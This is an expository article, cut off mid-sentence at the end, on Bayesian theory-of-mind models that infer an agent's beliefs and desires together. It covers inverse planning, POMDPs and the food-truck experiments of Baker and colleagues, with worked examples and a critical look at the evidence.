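# Inferring beliefs and desires together in Bayesian models of theory of mind

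## From inferring what someone wants to inferring what they also believe

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict what people do by attributing mental states to them, chiefly beliefs and desires. Cognitive scientists have built Bayesian models of this capacity since the mid-2000s. In these models, an observer, who may be a person or a program, watches a person act, called the agent, and infers the beliefs and desires behind the action. A desire is the utility the agent assigns to outcomes. A belief is a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, and the agent's beliefs can be wrong.

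Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, a student who walks from his dorm room to the campus library one Sunday morning and finds the door locked, because the library does not open on Sundays. The most obvious explanation is that he wants a book, thinks the library has it, and wrongly thinks the library is open. He may instead be almost sure it is closed, but need the book so badly that a slim chance justifies the walk. Or, if he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. The walk looks the same in every case, and an observer who misjudges what Harold believes will also misjudge what he wants.

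Baker and colleagues call such an inference ill-posed, meaning the data alone do not determine the answer. Context helps, because desperation is a better explanation if Harold turns up at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday, when nearly anyone would expect the door to be open.

### Prediction and its reverse

Much of the research on theory of mind in children uses the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. Sally puts her toy in a basket and goes out to play. While she is away, the toy is moved to a box. Researchers then ask the child where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who answers "the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the toy's actual location. Younger children tend to say the box, and performance rises from below chance to above chance in the third or fourth year of life. Researchers disagree about whether infants understand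 false beliefs much earlier. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes studies in which babies as young as six months seem to succeed when researchers measure spontaneous reactions, such as where they look, as well as objections from researchers who interpret those reactions differently.

In Sally's task, the child is told what Sally wants and what she saw, and has to work out what she will do. With Harold, we see the action and have to infer both what he wants and what he believes. Baker's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, which has the same title as the Harold paper, treats both kinds of inference as uses of one causal model. Beliefs and desires cause actions, so anyone who can compute the likely action from the mental states can also work backward from the action to the likely mental states.

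### Expected utility, softmax choice and Bayes' rule

An observer who wants to reason backwards first needs a forward rule for how people choose. These models take it from expected utility theory. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, as the agent sees it, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σₛ b(s) · U(a, s)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a possible state of the world, b(s) is the agent's degree of belief in that state, and U(a, s) is the agent's net utility from taking that action in that state. Suppose the book is worth 10 to Harold, the effort of walking subtracts 2, and he gives the library a 90% chance of being open. Walking then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, compared with 0 for staying in. If the book were worth 100 and the chance were 9%, the expected utility of walking would still be 0.09 × 100 − 2 = 7. The formula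 multiplies belief by desire, so a strong desire can make up for a weak belief.

People do not always take the best option, and an observer who assumed that they did would have no explanation for a slip. Modellers therefore use softmax choice, a rule under which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · EU(a))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the probability of each available action is its right-hand side divided by the total for all available actions. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If walking has a value of 7 and staying in has a value of 0, Harold walks with probability 0.97 when β is 0.5 and 0.67 when β is 0.1. When β is 0, he walks with probability 0.5, whatever the values are.

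Bayes' rule then turns the forward rule around:

P(h | a) ∝ P(a | h) · P(h)

The letter *h* stands for a hypothesis about the agent's mind. Its prior, P(h), is the probability the observer gives it before the agent acts, and its likelihood, P(a | h), comes from the softmax rule. For example, an observer might start with 45% on Harold being mistaken about Sundays (book worth 10, chance 90%), 15% on his being desperate (book worth 100, chance 9%), and 40% on his being informed (book worth 10, knows the library is closed). At β = 0.5, a mistaken or desperate Harold would walk with probability 0.97, and an informed one with probability 0.27. After seeing Harold walk, the observer updates the probabilities of the three hypotheses to 63%, 21% and 16%, respectively.

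So the walk is strong evidence against the informed Harold. It doesn't help the observer distinguish the mistaken Harold from the desperate one, because either would have set out. The odds between those two stay at three to one, which comes entirely from the prior.

None of this requires people to actually compute expected utilities. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) say explicitly that their theory describes how people think others act, and they acknowledge that utility theory fails to predict actual behaviour in many economic settings. That failure is not a problem for a psychologist modelling the observer, but it is a serious one for anyone who hopes to use the same inference to find out what people want.

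### Inverse planning with a fully informed agent

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put these pieces together for a simpler problem than Harold's. Inverse planning means asking which mental states would lead a roughly rational planner to act as the agent did. Their agent moves through a maze and has full knowledge of it, so its belief is just the truth and only its goal is hidden. The observer computes a posterior, that is, a probability for each goal after seeing the actions:

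P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) · P(Goal | Environment)

The likelihood comes from a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice by an agent who can see the whole state of the world. Until the agent reaches its goal, each step north, south, east or west carries a penalty of 1, and each diagonal step a penalty of √2. Good plans are therefore short paths, though the softmax rule allows some detours.

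For their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of an "alien" crossing a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. They paused each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. The wall in the alien's path was sometimes solid and sometimes had a gap. When the alien went round a solid wall, participants could not tell whether it was heading for A or B, since it had no other route. When a gap offered a shortcut to B and the alien still went round, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B because it had not taken the shortcut.

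The simplest version of the model, with one fixed goal, correlated with participants' judgments at 0.82. Allowing for a subgoal on the way raised this to 0.93, and allowing the agent to change its goal partway raised it to 0.97. But a crude rule that uses only the alien's latest step scored 0.96, so most of the animations can't show whether participants reason about plans or just look at where the alien is heading. Trials with a gap in the wall can show this, at moments when the latest step fits A and B equally well but the earlier route fits one better. At those moments, participants used the whole path, as the planning models do.

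A later experiment gives stronger evidence for planning. Baker and colleagues showed 23 participants one or more complete paths by the same alien and asked which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The predictions of the model with subgoals correlated with participants' answers at 0.96. The other versions of the model, and the crude rule once extended to make such predictions, correlated at 0.54 or less.

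A closely related problem in computer science is inverse reinforcement learning, the task of recovering a reward function (a score for states or actions) from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that many reward functions fit even optimal behaviour. Economists use a related method, called revealed preference, to infer what a person prefers from what she chooses among her options, and Baker describes theory of mind as a kind of "intuitive economics".

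### When the agent is mistaken

The 2009 models can explain a detour as erratic behavior, a change of goal, or an errand the agent had to run first. They cannot represent an agent who was wrong about where something was. The models assume that Harold knows the library is closed, so he cannot sensibly have gone there for a book. Either his walk was a lapse, or he wanted something at the locked door. When someone acts on a false belief, goal-only inference can therefore wrongly conclude that they wanted the outcome.

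Baker and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that they had left beliefs out. One reason they gave was that optimal planning is intractable for an agent with only a partial view of the world, so any model of it needs approximations. Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006) had already included beliefs on a smaller scale in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, which presents two causal models of the false-belief task, each with one variable for Sally's belief and another for her desire. In the "copy theorist" model, her belief always matches the world. In the "perspective theorist" model, it depends on what she could see, so if she was out of the room when the toy was moved from the basket, she will probably go on believing it is there. In both models, Sally goes where she thinks the toy is if she wants it, and picks a place at random if she wants anything else.

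Suppose Sally looks in the basket while the toy is in the box. Under the priors that Goodman and colleagues chose for their simulations, there is on average a 9% chance that Sally wants something other than her toy, and a 17% chance that she changes her belief without having seen the move (someone might have told her). Before she acts, a copy theorist gives her less than a 5% chance of going to the basket. If she goes there, the copy theorist can only explain it by concluding that she wanted the basket, so the probability that she wanted something other than her toy rises from 9% to 100%. A perspective theorist gives her about an 80% chance of going to the basket, and once she does, the probability that she wanted something else falls to roughly 6%. The two theorists start with the same assumptions about Sally's desires but reach different conclusions because they differ over what she is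 able to believe.

Some children reason a little like the copy theorist. Goodman and colleagues read picture-book versions of the story to 49 children aged three and four at a science museum. They asked the children to predict where the character would look, and then to explain where the character did look. Of the 45 who passed a memory check, 15 predicted the toy's new location in both books, 20 predicted the original location in both, and 10 changed their answer between books. Those who always predicted the new location were more likely than those who always predicted the original one to explain the character's action by desire. One of them said of Sally's trip to the basket, "well, that's where she wants to look". Every child who changed answers switched to the perspective theorist's prediction, and did so only after an outcome that had surprised them.

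The explanations are weaker evidence than the predictions, because only two of the 15 copy-theorist children invented a new desire for Sally outright, far below the model's 100%. Still, the pattern fits the predominant view in developmental psychology that young children can reason about desires before they can reason about beliefs, which Steglich-Petersen and Michael set out to explain.

An observer can make the same mistake about an agent who is merely ignorant. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two puppets each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said "yuck". Asked which puppet had never seen these fruits before, four-year-olds picked the one that disliked its choice. A goal-only observer would have concluded that both puppets liked rambutans. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues conclude more generally that a choice is weaker evidence of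 a stable preference when the agent may have been ignorant or mistaken about what it would bring.

The 2006 model covers two hiding places and a single search, and some of its parameters make sense only for that task. Baker and colleagues name it as a precursor of their 2011 model, which had to handle an agent who walks around and revises its beliefs as it sees more. They replaced the fully informed planner of 2009 with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step choice by an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. The observer in the 2011 model computes a joint posterior, which gives a probability for each pairing of a belief with a desire.

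## How the food-truck model infers beliefs and desires together

Baker and colleagues built their 2011 model around a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks visit his campus, one Korean (K), one Lebanese (L) and one Mexican (M), but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is missing on any given day. From his office door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean truck.

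An observer would naturally conclude that he wanted Mexican food, although the Mexican truck is nowhere in the scene. To draw that conclusion, the observer has to suppose he thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building. But the only evidence for that belief is that he passed up the Korean truck, which makes sense only if he wanted something else more.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) applied a fuller version of the model to the same scene. Both versions are called Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), and both extend inverse planning to agents who see only part of the world and act on their beliefs about it.

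### The parts of a POMDP

Unlike the agent in the 2009 maze models, the agent in a POMDP can be unsure of the state of the world. The idea comes from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied it to planning problems in artificial intelligence. A POMDP has six parts, which correspond to the food-truck scene as follows:

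- **States.** A state combines the student's position on a grid with the arrangement of the trucks. He always knows his position, but he may not know the arrangement. If one or both spots can be empty, there are 13 possible arrangements.
- **Actions.** The student can step north, south, east or west, stay where he is, or eat.
- **Transitions.** These are the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A step usually works, with a small chance that nothing happens. Walking into a wall has no effect, and the trucks stay where they are.
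- **Rewards.** Every action costs 1. Eating at a truck brings a reward that depends on how much the student likes that truck. After he eats, there are no further costs or rewards, so he has to weigh a better lunch against a longer walk.
- **Observations.** The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, in all directions. The technical name for this region is an isovist.
- **Observation probabilities.** These give the chance of each observation, for each position and each arrangement of trucks. The 2011 model includes a small chance that the student fails to notice something in plain view.

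An agent that doesn't know the state keeps a probability distribution over the possible states and plans from that. This distribution is the student's belief, and the reward function is his desire, so a POMDP contains both things the observer wants to infer.

The student in this model thinks about the trucks and walls but not about the observer, so his walk around the building isn't meant to communicate anything. An observer who suspected that he was acting for an audience would need a more complicated model, in which agents reason about each other.

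### Perception, belief and planning

Baker and colleagues connect these parts with three principles, which they call perception, inference and planning.

The student sees the far spot if no building blocks his view of it, and the observer can work out from the map when he can see it.

Inference here means the student's own inference about the trucks. He updates his belief by Bayes' rule:

b_new(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) · b_old(y)

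Here *y* is an arrangement of the trucks, *x* is the student's position, and *o* is what he sees from there. At his office door, he sees the Korean truck in the near spot. If he never misses anything, that observation has zero probability under any arrangement without the Korean truck in that spot, so he rules out ten of the 13 arrangements. The three that remain have the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing in the far spot. He rescales their probabilities to add up to one. When he gets around the building and sees the Lebanese truck, he rules out two more and is certain of the arrangement.

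Planning follows the same expected-utility and softmax rules that applied to Harold and the library, but the student makes a series of choices instead of one, and he can learn something between choices. The value of walking around the building therefore has to include his option of coming back if he doesn't like what he finds.

This explains why the model can produce exploration without giving the student a separate desire for information. Baker and colleagues give the example of a wall with a window that the student can see through but can't climb through. If the window is closer than the end of the wall, the model will in some cases predict that he goes to the window first, because looking can save him a longer walk. People might describe this as a goal of finding out which truck is there, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't explicitly represent such a goal.

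For a single observation followed by a single action, they write the observer's inference as

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) · Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) · Pr(P | S) · Pr(B₀, D, S)

Pr stands for probability, because P is the percept, or what the student sees. S is the situation, D is his desires, and A is his action. B₀ is his belief before he looks, B₁ is his belief afterwards, and B stands for the two together.

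From right to left, the terms on the right-hand side are the observer's prior over what the student initially believes, what he wants and how things really are, Pr(B₀, D, S); the perception principle, Pr(P | S); the belief update, Pr(B₁ | P, B₀); and the softmax planner, Pr(A | B₁, D).

Some of the model's assumptions come from the variables each factor leaves out. The action depends on B₁ and D but not directly on S, so a truck's actual location can affect what the student does only through his beliefs. This lets the model represent false beliefs. The belief update doesn't depend on D, so the student's desires don't affect how he interprets the evidence. An observer who expected wishful thinking would have to make the belief update depend on D.

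With a longer path, the observer repeats the calculation at every step, and each updated belief becomes the starting belief for the next step. The result is the joint posterior

P(bₜ, r | x₁, …, x_T, y)

where bₜ is the student's belief at time *t*, *r* is his reward function, the x's are his positions up to time *T*, and *y* is the actual arrangement of the trucks. The time *T* can be later than *t*. The observer can therefore watch the whole walk and then ask what the student believed before he set off. His desires stay the same throughout, while his beliefs can change at every step.

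The situation S also appears on the left side of the single-step equation, so the observer can infer it too. Suppose the observer can't see the far spot either, and the student goes around the building and doesn't come back. The observer can conclude that a truck is parked there and that the student probably likes it better than the Korean truck.

### Six combinations of belief and desire

The calculation is easy to follow by hand in a much smaller version of the problem. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Baker and colleagues.

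Suppose that the student can reach the Korean truck at no cost. Walking around the building to check the far spot costs 2, and going back from there to the Korean truck costs 2 more. He never misses what is in front of him, and the softmax parameter β is 1. He has one of three sets of desires:

- Mexican is his favourite (M is worth 10, K 5 and L 0).
- Lebanese is his favourite (L is worth 10, K 5 and M 0).
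- Korean is his favourite (K is worth 10, and L and M are worth 5 each).

He also starts with one of two beliefs, giving an 80% chance either to M being in the far spot or to L being there. In both cases, he splits the remaining 20% equally between the other truck being there and the spot being empty. Three desires and two beliefs make six pairs, and the observer initially gives each pair a probability of one in six.

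The student's first choice is between eating at K and checking the far spot. If he checks, he will then take the better of two options, which are eating at whatever truck he finds and going back to K. The expected utility of checking is therefore

EU(check) = −2 + Σₛ b(s) · max(U(s), U(K) − 2)

where *s* runs over the possible contents of the far spot. If the spot is empty, he can only go back.

Suppose a student wants M and expects to find it. If he finds M, he eats there, which is worth 10. If he finds L or nothing, he goes back to K, which is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Checking is therefore worth −2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6, compared with 5 for eating at K straight away. Under the softmax rule, this difference of 1.6 gives him an 83% chance of checking.

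If the same student expects L, checking is worth −2 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.7, and the chance that he checks falls to 4%. The calculation for a student who loves Lebanese food is the same with L and M swapped. A student whose favourite is K will want to go back to K whatever he finds, so checking is worth 6, while eating at K straight away is worth 10. He checks with a probability of 2%, whatever he expects to find.

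The rest of the calculation is multiplying and rescaling. The table gives the results for all six pairs.

| Favourite | Expected in far spot | Chance of checking | Posterior after the check | Chance of turning back from L | Posterior after turning back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | M | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| M | L | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| L | L | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| L | M | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
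| K | M | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| K | L | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

When the student has walked around the building but hasn't yet done anything there, the observer knows no more than at the start about which truck he expected. The three pairs in which he expected M still add up to 0.50, and so do the three in which he expected L. But the observer has learned a lot about how the student's belief and desire go together. The probability that he either wants M and expected M, or wants L and expected L, has risen from 0.33 to 0.94.

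Then the student sees the Lebanese truck and becomes certain that L is there. The observer's six probabilities don't change, because the observer already knew that L was there and the student would have seen it whatever he wanted or expected.

His next move is more informative. If L is his favourite, he compares 10 for eating there with 3 for going back, and turns back about once in 1,100 times. If M is his favourite, he compares 0 with 3, and if K is, he compares 5 with 8. In both cases he turns back 95% of the time.

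When he turns back, the probability that M is his favourite rises to 0.96, and the probability that he expected M rises to 0.94. The return fits just as well with K having been his favourite all along, but that hypothesis had already lost most of its probability because someone who preferred K would have been very unlikely to walk around the building.

The 0.94 is the observer's confidence about the student's belief, which is itself a probability, either 80% or 10% on M. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.1, or about 0.76, as the observer's best estimate of the probability the student assigned to M. Averaging in the same way gives estimated utilities of 9.8 for M, 5.2 for K and 0.2 for L. Baker and colleagues compute averages like these from the full model and compare them with people's ratings.

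The conclusions depend on the assumed penalty for walking and the assumed reliability of the student's choices. If β is 0.5 instead of 1, the observer gives more weight to the possibility that the student was just wandering, and the final figures fall from 0.96 and 0.94 to 0.76 and 0.73. If walking carries no penalty (with β back at 1), they fall to 0.61 and 0.57. A student who loves Korean food would then lose nothing by looking around first, so the detour is much weaker evidence of what he wants.

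The return trip is informative only because he had an alternative. If the far spot had been empty, he would have gone back to K whatever he wanted, and the observer would have been left with a probability of 0.47 for each of the two matching pairs.

### What a true-belief observer concludes

A true-belief observer assumes that the agent knows the real state of the world, so it infers only the agent's desires. Baker and colleagues built one, TrueBelief, as a simplified special case of their model to test whether people's judgments require more than inferring desires.

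This observer starts with the same three sets of desires, each with a probability of one third. It assumes the student knows that L is behind the building. When the student sets off in that direction, the obvious explanation is that he wants L, so the probability that L is his favourite rises to 0.96. When he then reaches the Lebanese truck and leaves it, that probability falls to about 0.02, and M and K rise to about 0.49 each.

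M and K tie because a well-informed student would act the same way whichever of them was his favourite. He knows that M isn't on campus, so the 10 units that M is worth to him don't affect his decisions. He only has to compare K with L, and he prefers K by 5 units in both cases, so he should have gone straight to K. The true-belief observer can only attribute the detour to chance, and the softmax rule makes the detour equally unlikely in both cases.

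An observer can learn how much someone wants an absent thing only by allowing that the person might have thought it was there. The whole walk had a probability of about 1% under the true-belief observer's assumptions and about 14% under the joint observer's. So the walk is evidence, by a factor of about 12, that the student did not know what was behind the building.

### What "joint" means

The joint observer's conclusions about the student's beliefs and desires depend on each other. When the student turns back, he has already seen the Lebanese truck, so his earlier expectations no longer matter, and his choice between L and K depends only on his tastes. Turning back is therefore direct evidence only about his desires. But it also raises the probability that he had expected M from 0.50 to 0.94. If he loved L, he would have gone around the building expecting L, and turning back almost rules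 out that he loves L.

An observer could instead keep separate lists of probabilities for desires and beliefs, discarding the information about how they pair up. After the check, the desire list would have 0.49 for M, 0.49 for L and 0.02 for K, and the belief list would have 0.50 for each expectation. When the student turns back, this observer would still conclude, with a probability of 0.96, that M is his favourite. But the belief list would stay at 0.50, because nothing connects it to the student's turning back.

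Evidence about the student's beliefs also changes what the joint observer infers about his desires. Suppose that after the whole walk, a reliable friend tells the observer that the student had been expecting L. The probability that M is his favourite then drops from 0.96 to 0.65, and the probability that K is his favourite rises from 0.04 to 0.33. A student who expected L had little reason to check, so it becomes more likely that he was walking aimlessly.

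Baker and colleagues call this joint inference. The observer considers combinations of beliefs and desires, and the posterior distributions for the two are coupled, so learning about one can change what the observer infers about the other. They present it as a claim at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what a system computes and leaves open how. A person might therefore reach coupled conclusions without holding all the combinations in mind at once.

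They suggest that an observer could take a shortcut by first treating all the student's possible beliefs as equally likely and inferring his desires from the whole path, while keeping track of what he could see. The observer could then use those desires to work out what the student most probably believed at the start.

In the small example, this would mean first assuming that the student gave M, L and nothing one chance in three each. Given his path, the probability that M is his favourite is then 0.90. If the observer takes that as settled and goes back to the two possible beliefs, the probability that he expected M is 0.96. The full calculation gave 0.96 and 0.94 for these two probabilities. The shortcut reaches the same explanation in two passes, without comparing all six pairs.

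One view in psychology is that the observer predicts the student's actions by reasoning with a theory of how minds work. Another is that the observer simulates the student, running their own planning process as if they were the one looking for lunch. In discussing the earlier maze models, Baker and colleagues pointed out that inverse planning is compatible with both views. They proposed telling the two apart by measuring how people plan in some situation and testing whether inverting those same plans predicts how they interpret others in the same situation.

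### Grids and approximate plans

With three possible desires and two possible beliefs, the observer can check all six pairs. In the real problem, a truck's utility could be any number and a belief could be any probability distribution, so there are infinitely many pairs. The published models replace them with a finite grid of values.

In the 2011 version, Baker and colleagues allowed seven possible rewards for each truck, from −20 to 100 in steps of 20. They chose this range to suit the size of their maps, since a reward matters only relative to the number of steps needed to reach it. With three trucks, there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible sets of desires. They also used a grid with a resolution of seven for beliefs. If that means seven evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, there are 28 ways to divide the student's belief among the three possible contents of the far spot, which gives 343 × 28 =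 9,604 pairs of beliefs and desires. The 2017 version also uses discrete, roughly uniform grids.

A computer can easily handle 9,604 pairs, but the number grows quickly when there is more to be uncertain about. If the student could see neither parking spot when he set off, his belief would have to cover all 13 arrangements, and the same seven levels would allow 18,564 different beliefs instead of 28.

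The observer also needs to know how each of these hypothetical students would act, which requires solving a planning problem for each set of desires. A POMDP solution covers every belief the agent might have, so the 2011 model needs one solution for each of the 343 reward functions instead of one for each of the 9,604 pairs of belief and desire.

Even one exact solution can be very hard to compute, because a plan has to specify what the agent will do after everything it might see. Suppose an agent has six possible actions and can make any of three observations after each one. A two-step plan specifies a first action and then a second action for each of the three observations, so it involves four choices with six options each, which gives 1,296 possible plans. A three-step plan involves 13 choices, which gives about 13 billion possible plans, and the number of four-step plans has 32 digits.

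Good algorithms discard most of these plans without examining them. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) found the existing exact methods very inefficient and developed a faster one. But more than two decades later, Baker and colleagues still described optimal POMDP planning as intractable in general.

They therefore use approximate plans. The 2011 model uses point-based value iteration, which computes good plans for a finite set of sample beliefs and uses the results to estimate the value of the beliefs in between. In 2017, Baker and colleagues used a grid-based approximation for the scene with two parking spots and a point-based method for a second set of scenes, where more was hidden from the observer. They report that such methods efficiently find nearly optimal plans on maps this small, and that solvers of the time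 could handle some problems with millions of states.

The choice of approximation can affect what the observer infers, because the softmax rule uses the estimated values to compute every likelihood. If a solver undervalues exploration, for instance, the observer will expect less exploration and treat a detour as stronger evidence than it is. Baker and colleagues leave testing a wider range of solvers to future work, both to scale the model up and to find out which approximations resemble the ones people use. Later researchers have combined inverse planning with language models to handle more open-ended scenes, where nobody can write out the grid in advance.

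## What adults inferred in the food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues showed adults short animations of the student's search for lunch to test whether people reason about him as the model does. Participants saw the campus from above, with the areas the student could not see shaded grey. They rated on seven-point scales how much he liked each of the three trucks. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

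The animations varied in the layout of the buildings, the starting point, the route, and whether one or two trucks were on campus. The student might go straight to the Korean truck, or look behind the building before choosing where to eat. Some animations ended with his meal, and others stopped as soon as he could see the far spot. Baker and colleagues removed impossible combinations, such as paths through walls, which left 78 animations. They changed the student's name and colour each time and shuffled the truck labels so that participants would not assume they were watching the same person again.

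### One experiment, analysed twice

The experiment in the 2011 paper and the first of two experiments in the 2017 article are almost certainly the same one. Both had 17 participants from MIT's subject pool, six women and eleven men, and in both the researchers excluded one man who did not understand the instructions. The 78 animations and the rating scales also match. The 2017 results are therefore a second analysis of the same 16 people's ratings, not a replication.

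The two analyses use different subsets of the animations. In 2011, Baker and colleagues analysed only the 54 that ended with a meal. Many participants had said afterwards that the unfinished animations confused them, and their ratings of these varied more. In 2017, Baker and colleagues restored the unfinished animations and removed five in which the student's route made no sense under the model, which left 73.

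### What participants concluded

When the student turned back from the Lebanese truck, participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese. They also judged that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. The model predicts both judgments.

The model also predicts when people will be unsure. If the student went straight to the Korean truck, participants concluded that he liked it best but could say little about the other two. If he looked behind the building, found an empty spot and came back, they could not tell whether he had hoped for Mexican or Lebanese food. The distance he had to walk to see the far spot also affected how strong their conclusions were, in the direction the model predicts.

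The student always stopped for a single frame when the far spot came into view, and some animations ended at that point. If the Lebanese truck was in that spot, participants took the pause as weak evidence that he had been hoping for something else, but if the spot was empty, they inferred nothing from the pause about which truck he had hoped for. Baker and colleagues' model predicts this without a rule for pauses. It assumes that every action, including standing still, reduces the student's utility, so a student who has just found his favourite truck has no reason to stop.

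### Taking the model apart

A good match with people's ratings doesn't show that every part of the model is needed. Baker and colleagues therefore compared the full model with reduced versions, each missing one part, and with a rule that doesn't refer to mental states at all:

- **TrueBelief** (called TrueBel in 2011) is the true-belief observer, which assumes that the student knows where every truck is.
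- **NoObs**, used only in 2011, lets the student start with a false belief but never update it, whatever he sees.
- **NoCost**, used only in 2017, assumes that walking is free.
- **MotionHeuristic**, also from 2017, predicts ratings directly from the student's movements. It has ten weights, five for desires and five for beliefs. They capture how far moving towards a truck, or towards an alternative, goes with a higher or lower rating, plus a constant for each rating.

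The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the predictions and ratings lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
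| NoObs | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| NoCost | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

For the 2017 figures, Baker and colleagues split the scenarios at random 100,000 times, each time fitting each model on one part and testing it on the other, and reported the median result. This keeps a model with many adjustable weights from scoring well just by fitting noise.

TrueBelief fails to predict the belief ratings partly because it can attribute only true beliefs to the student. Its failure still shows that participants didn't simply report what was in the far spot. The desire ratings are a fairer test. TrueBelief does moderately well on them, because people usually walk towards what they want, but it fails to infer a desire for an absent truck and falls well short of the full model.

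NoObs assumes that the student's belief never changes, so whenever he changes direction after seeing something, the model has to attribute an implausible belief to him from the start. NoCost infers beliefs poorly because it treats detours as effortless, which makes a detour weak evidence of what the student expected to find.

People's belief ratings were harder to predict than their desire ratings. Baker and colleagues connect this with the finding that children understand desires earlier than beliefs. They observe that a hand reaching for a glass shows what the person wants, but no movement shows so directly what she believes is in the glass.

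### How much the ratings can show

MotionHeuristic, which does not represent beliefs, predicts belief ratings about as well as BToM does (0.77 against 0.78, in the last column of the table). This is the least favorable result for BToM because, on this measure, participants could have judged the student's beliefs from a few associations between movements and ratings.

Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic matches people's ratings poorly despite its good correlation with them. Most of its predictions form a high cluster and a low cluster. These line up with the high and low ratings, which is enough for a good correlation, but the heuristic misses the differences within each cluster. It also does worse on desires than every other 2017 model, and its weights have to be refitted for each new task, whereas BToM's planning assumptions carry over. These are good reasons to prefer BToM overall,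 but they don't make the belief correlation itself evidence for it.

The model predicts how desire ratings differ between types of scenario, but not how they differ within a type. Baker and colleagues sort the 73 scenarios into seven types, according to how many trucks were present and what the student did. In one type, for example, two trucks are present and the student checks the far spot and turns back. Within a type, only the layout and the distances vary. Once the researchers controlled for type, the correlation between the model's predictions and the desire ratings was 0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

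They answer that there was little left to predict. Within a type, desire ratings hardly changed, and the model's predictions had only about a third as much variance for desires as for beliefs. That is a fair reply, but it means that the 73 scenarios provide much less evidence about desires than their number suggests. For desires, they amount to seven stories with three ratings each. A few rules, such as "if he turns down what he finds, he wanted what he didn't find", might predict those ratings as well as the model does, and MotionHeuristic contains no such rule.

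The belief ratings are more informative here, even though their overall correlation with the model is lower, because they did vary within scenario types. After controlling for the average of each type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios still correlated with the ratings at 0.28. This modest correlation is evidence that participants took the details of the map into account.

Baker and colleagues left five scenarios out of their 2017 analysis, saying that they analysed only scenarios with a rational interpretation. In these five, the student took the long way round a building when the short way would have shown him the far spot sooner, so no combination of belief and desire made the route sensible. Scenarios of this kind account for most of the largest gaps between the model and the ratings in the 2011 analysis. The 2017 correlations therefore describe how people interpret someone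 who plans well, although real people often plan badly.

All these correlations use averages over 16 people. Suppose half the participants were certain that the student expected the Mexican truck, and the other half rated all three possibilities equally. The average would look like moderate confidence, although nobody was moderately confident. The model could match that average without describing anyone's reasoning. Baker and colleagues do not address this in the article. The task also asked everyone about beliefs on every trial, so it can't show whether people think about beliefs when nobody asks.

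New data would help with several of these problems, but no independent group seems to have published a replication of the rating experiment. Later papers mostly reuse the scenario. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) applies a different algorithm to it and reaches the same conclusion about the student who turns back, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) adapts it as a test for language models. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) collected new human judgments from participants who watched an agent solve a puzzle with locked doors and hidden keys. A Bayesian model again fitted their judgments of goals and beliefs better than models without mental states. This extends the idea to a new task, but Tenenbaum is an author of both this paper and the food-truck studies.

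### Finding the food carts from someone else's search

The second experiment in the 2017 article tested whether people can also infer what is hidden from them by watching someone who can see it. Baker and colleagues recruited 200 people online but analysed the answers of only 176 because a server error lost the rest.

This time participants knew what the person wanted but not where the carts were. Three food carts, Afghani (A), Burmese (B) and Colombian (C), stood in three halls to the north, west and east. The person preferred A to B and B to C, and would keep searching until he found the best cart that was open. A and B might be closed, but C was always open. The six possible arrangements of the carts and four combinations of open and closed make 24 possible worlds. Participants saw only the person's path, and rated how likely each of the six arrangements was.

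In one of the paths, he starts where he can see the north hall, walks far enough to see into the west hall, and then comes back to eat in the north. It takes a few steps to work out what he must have seen:

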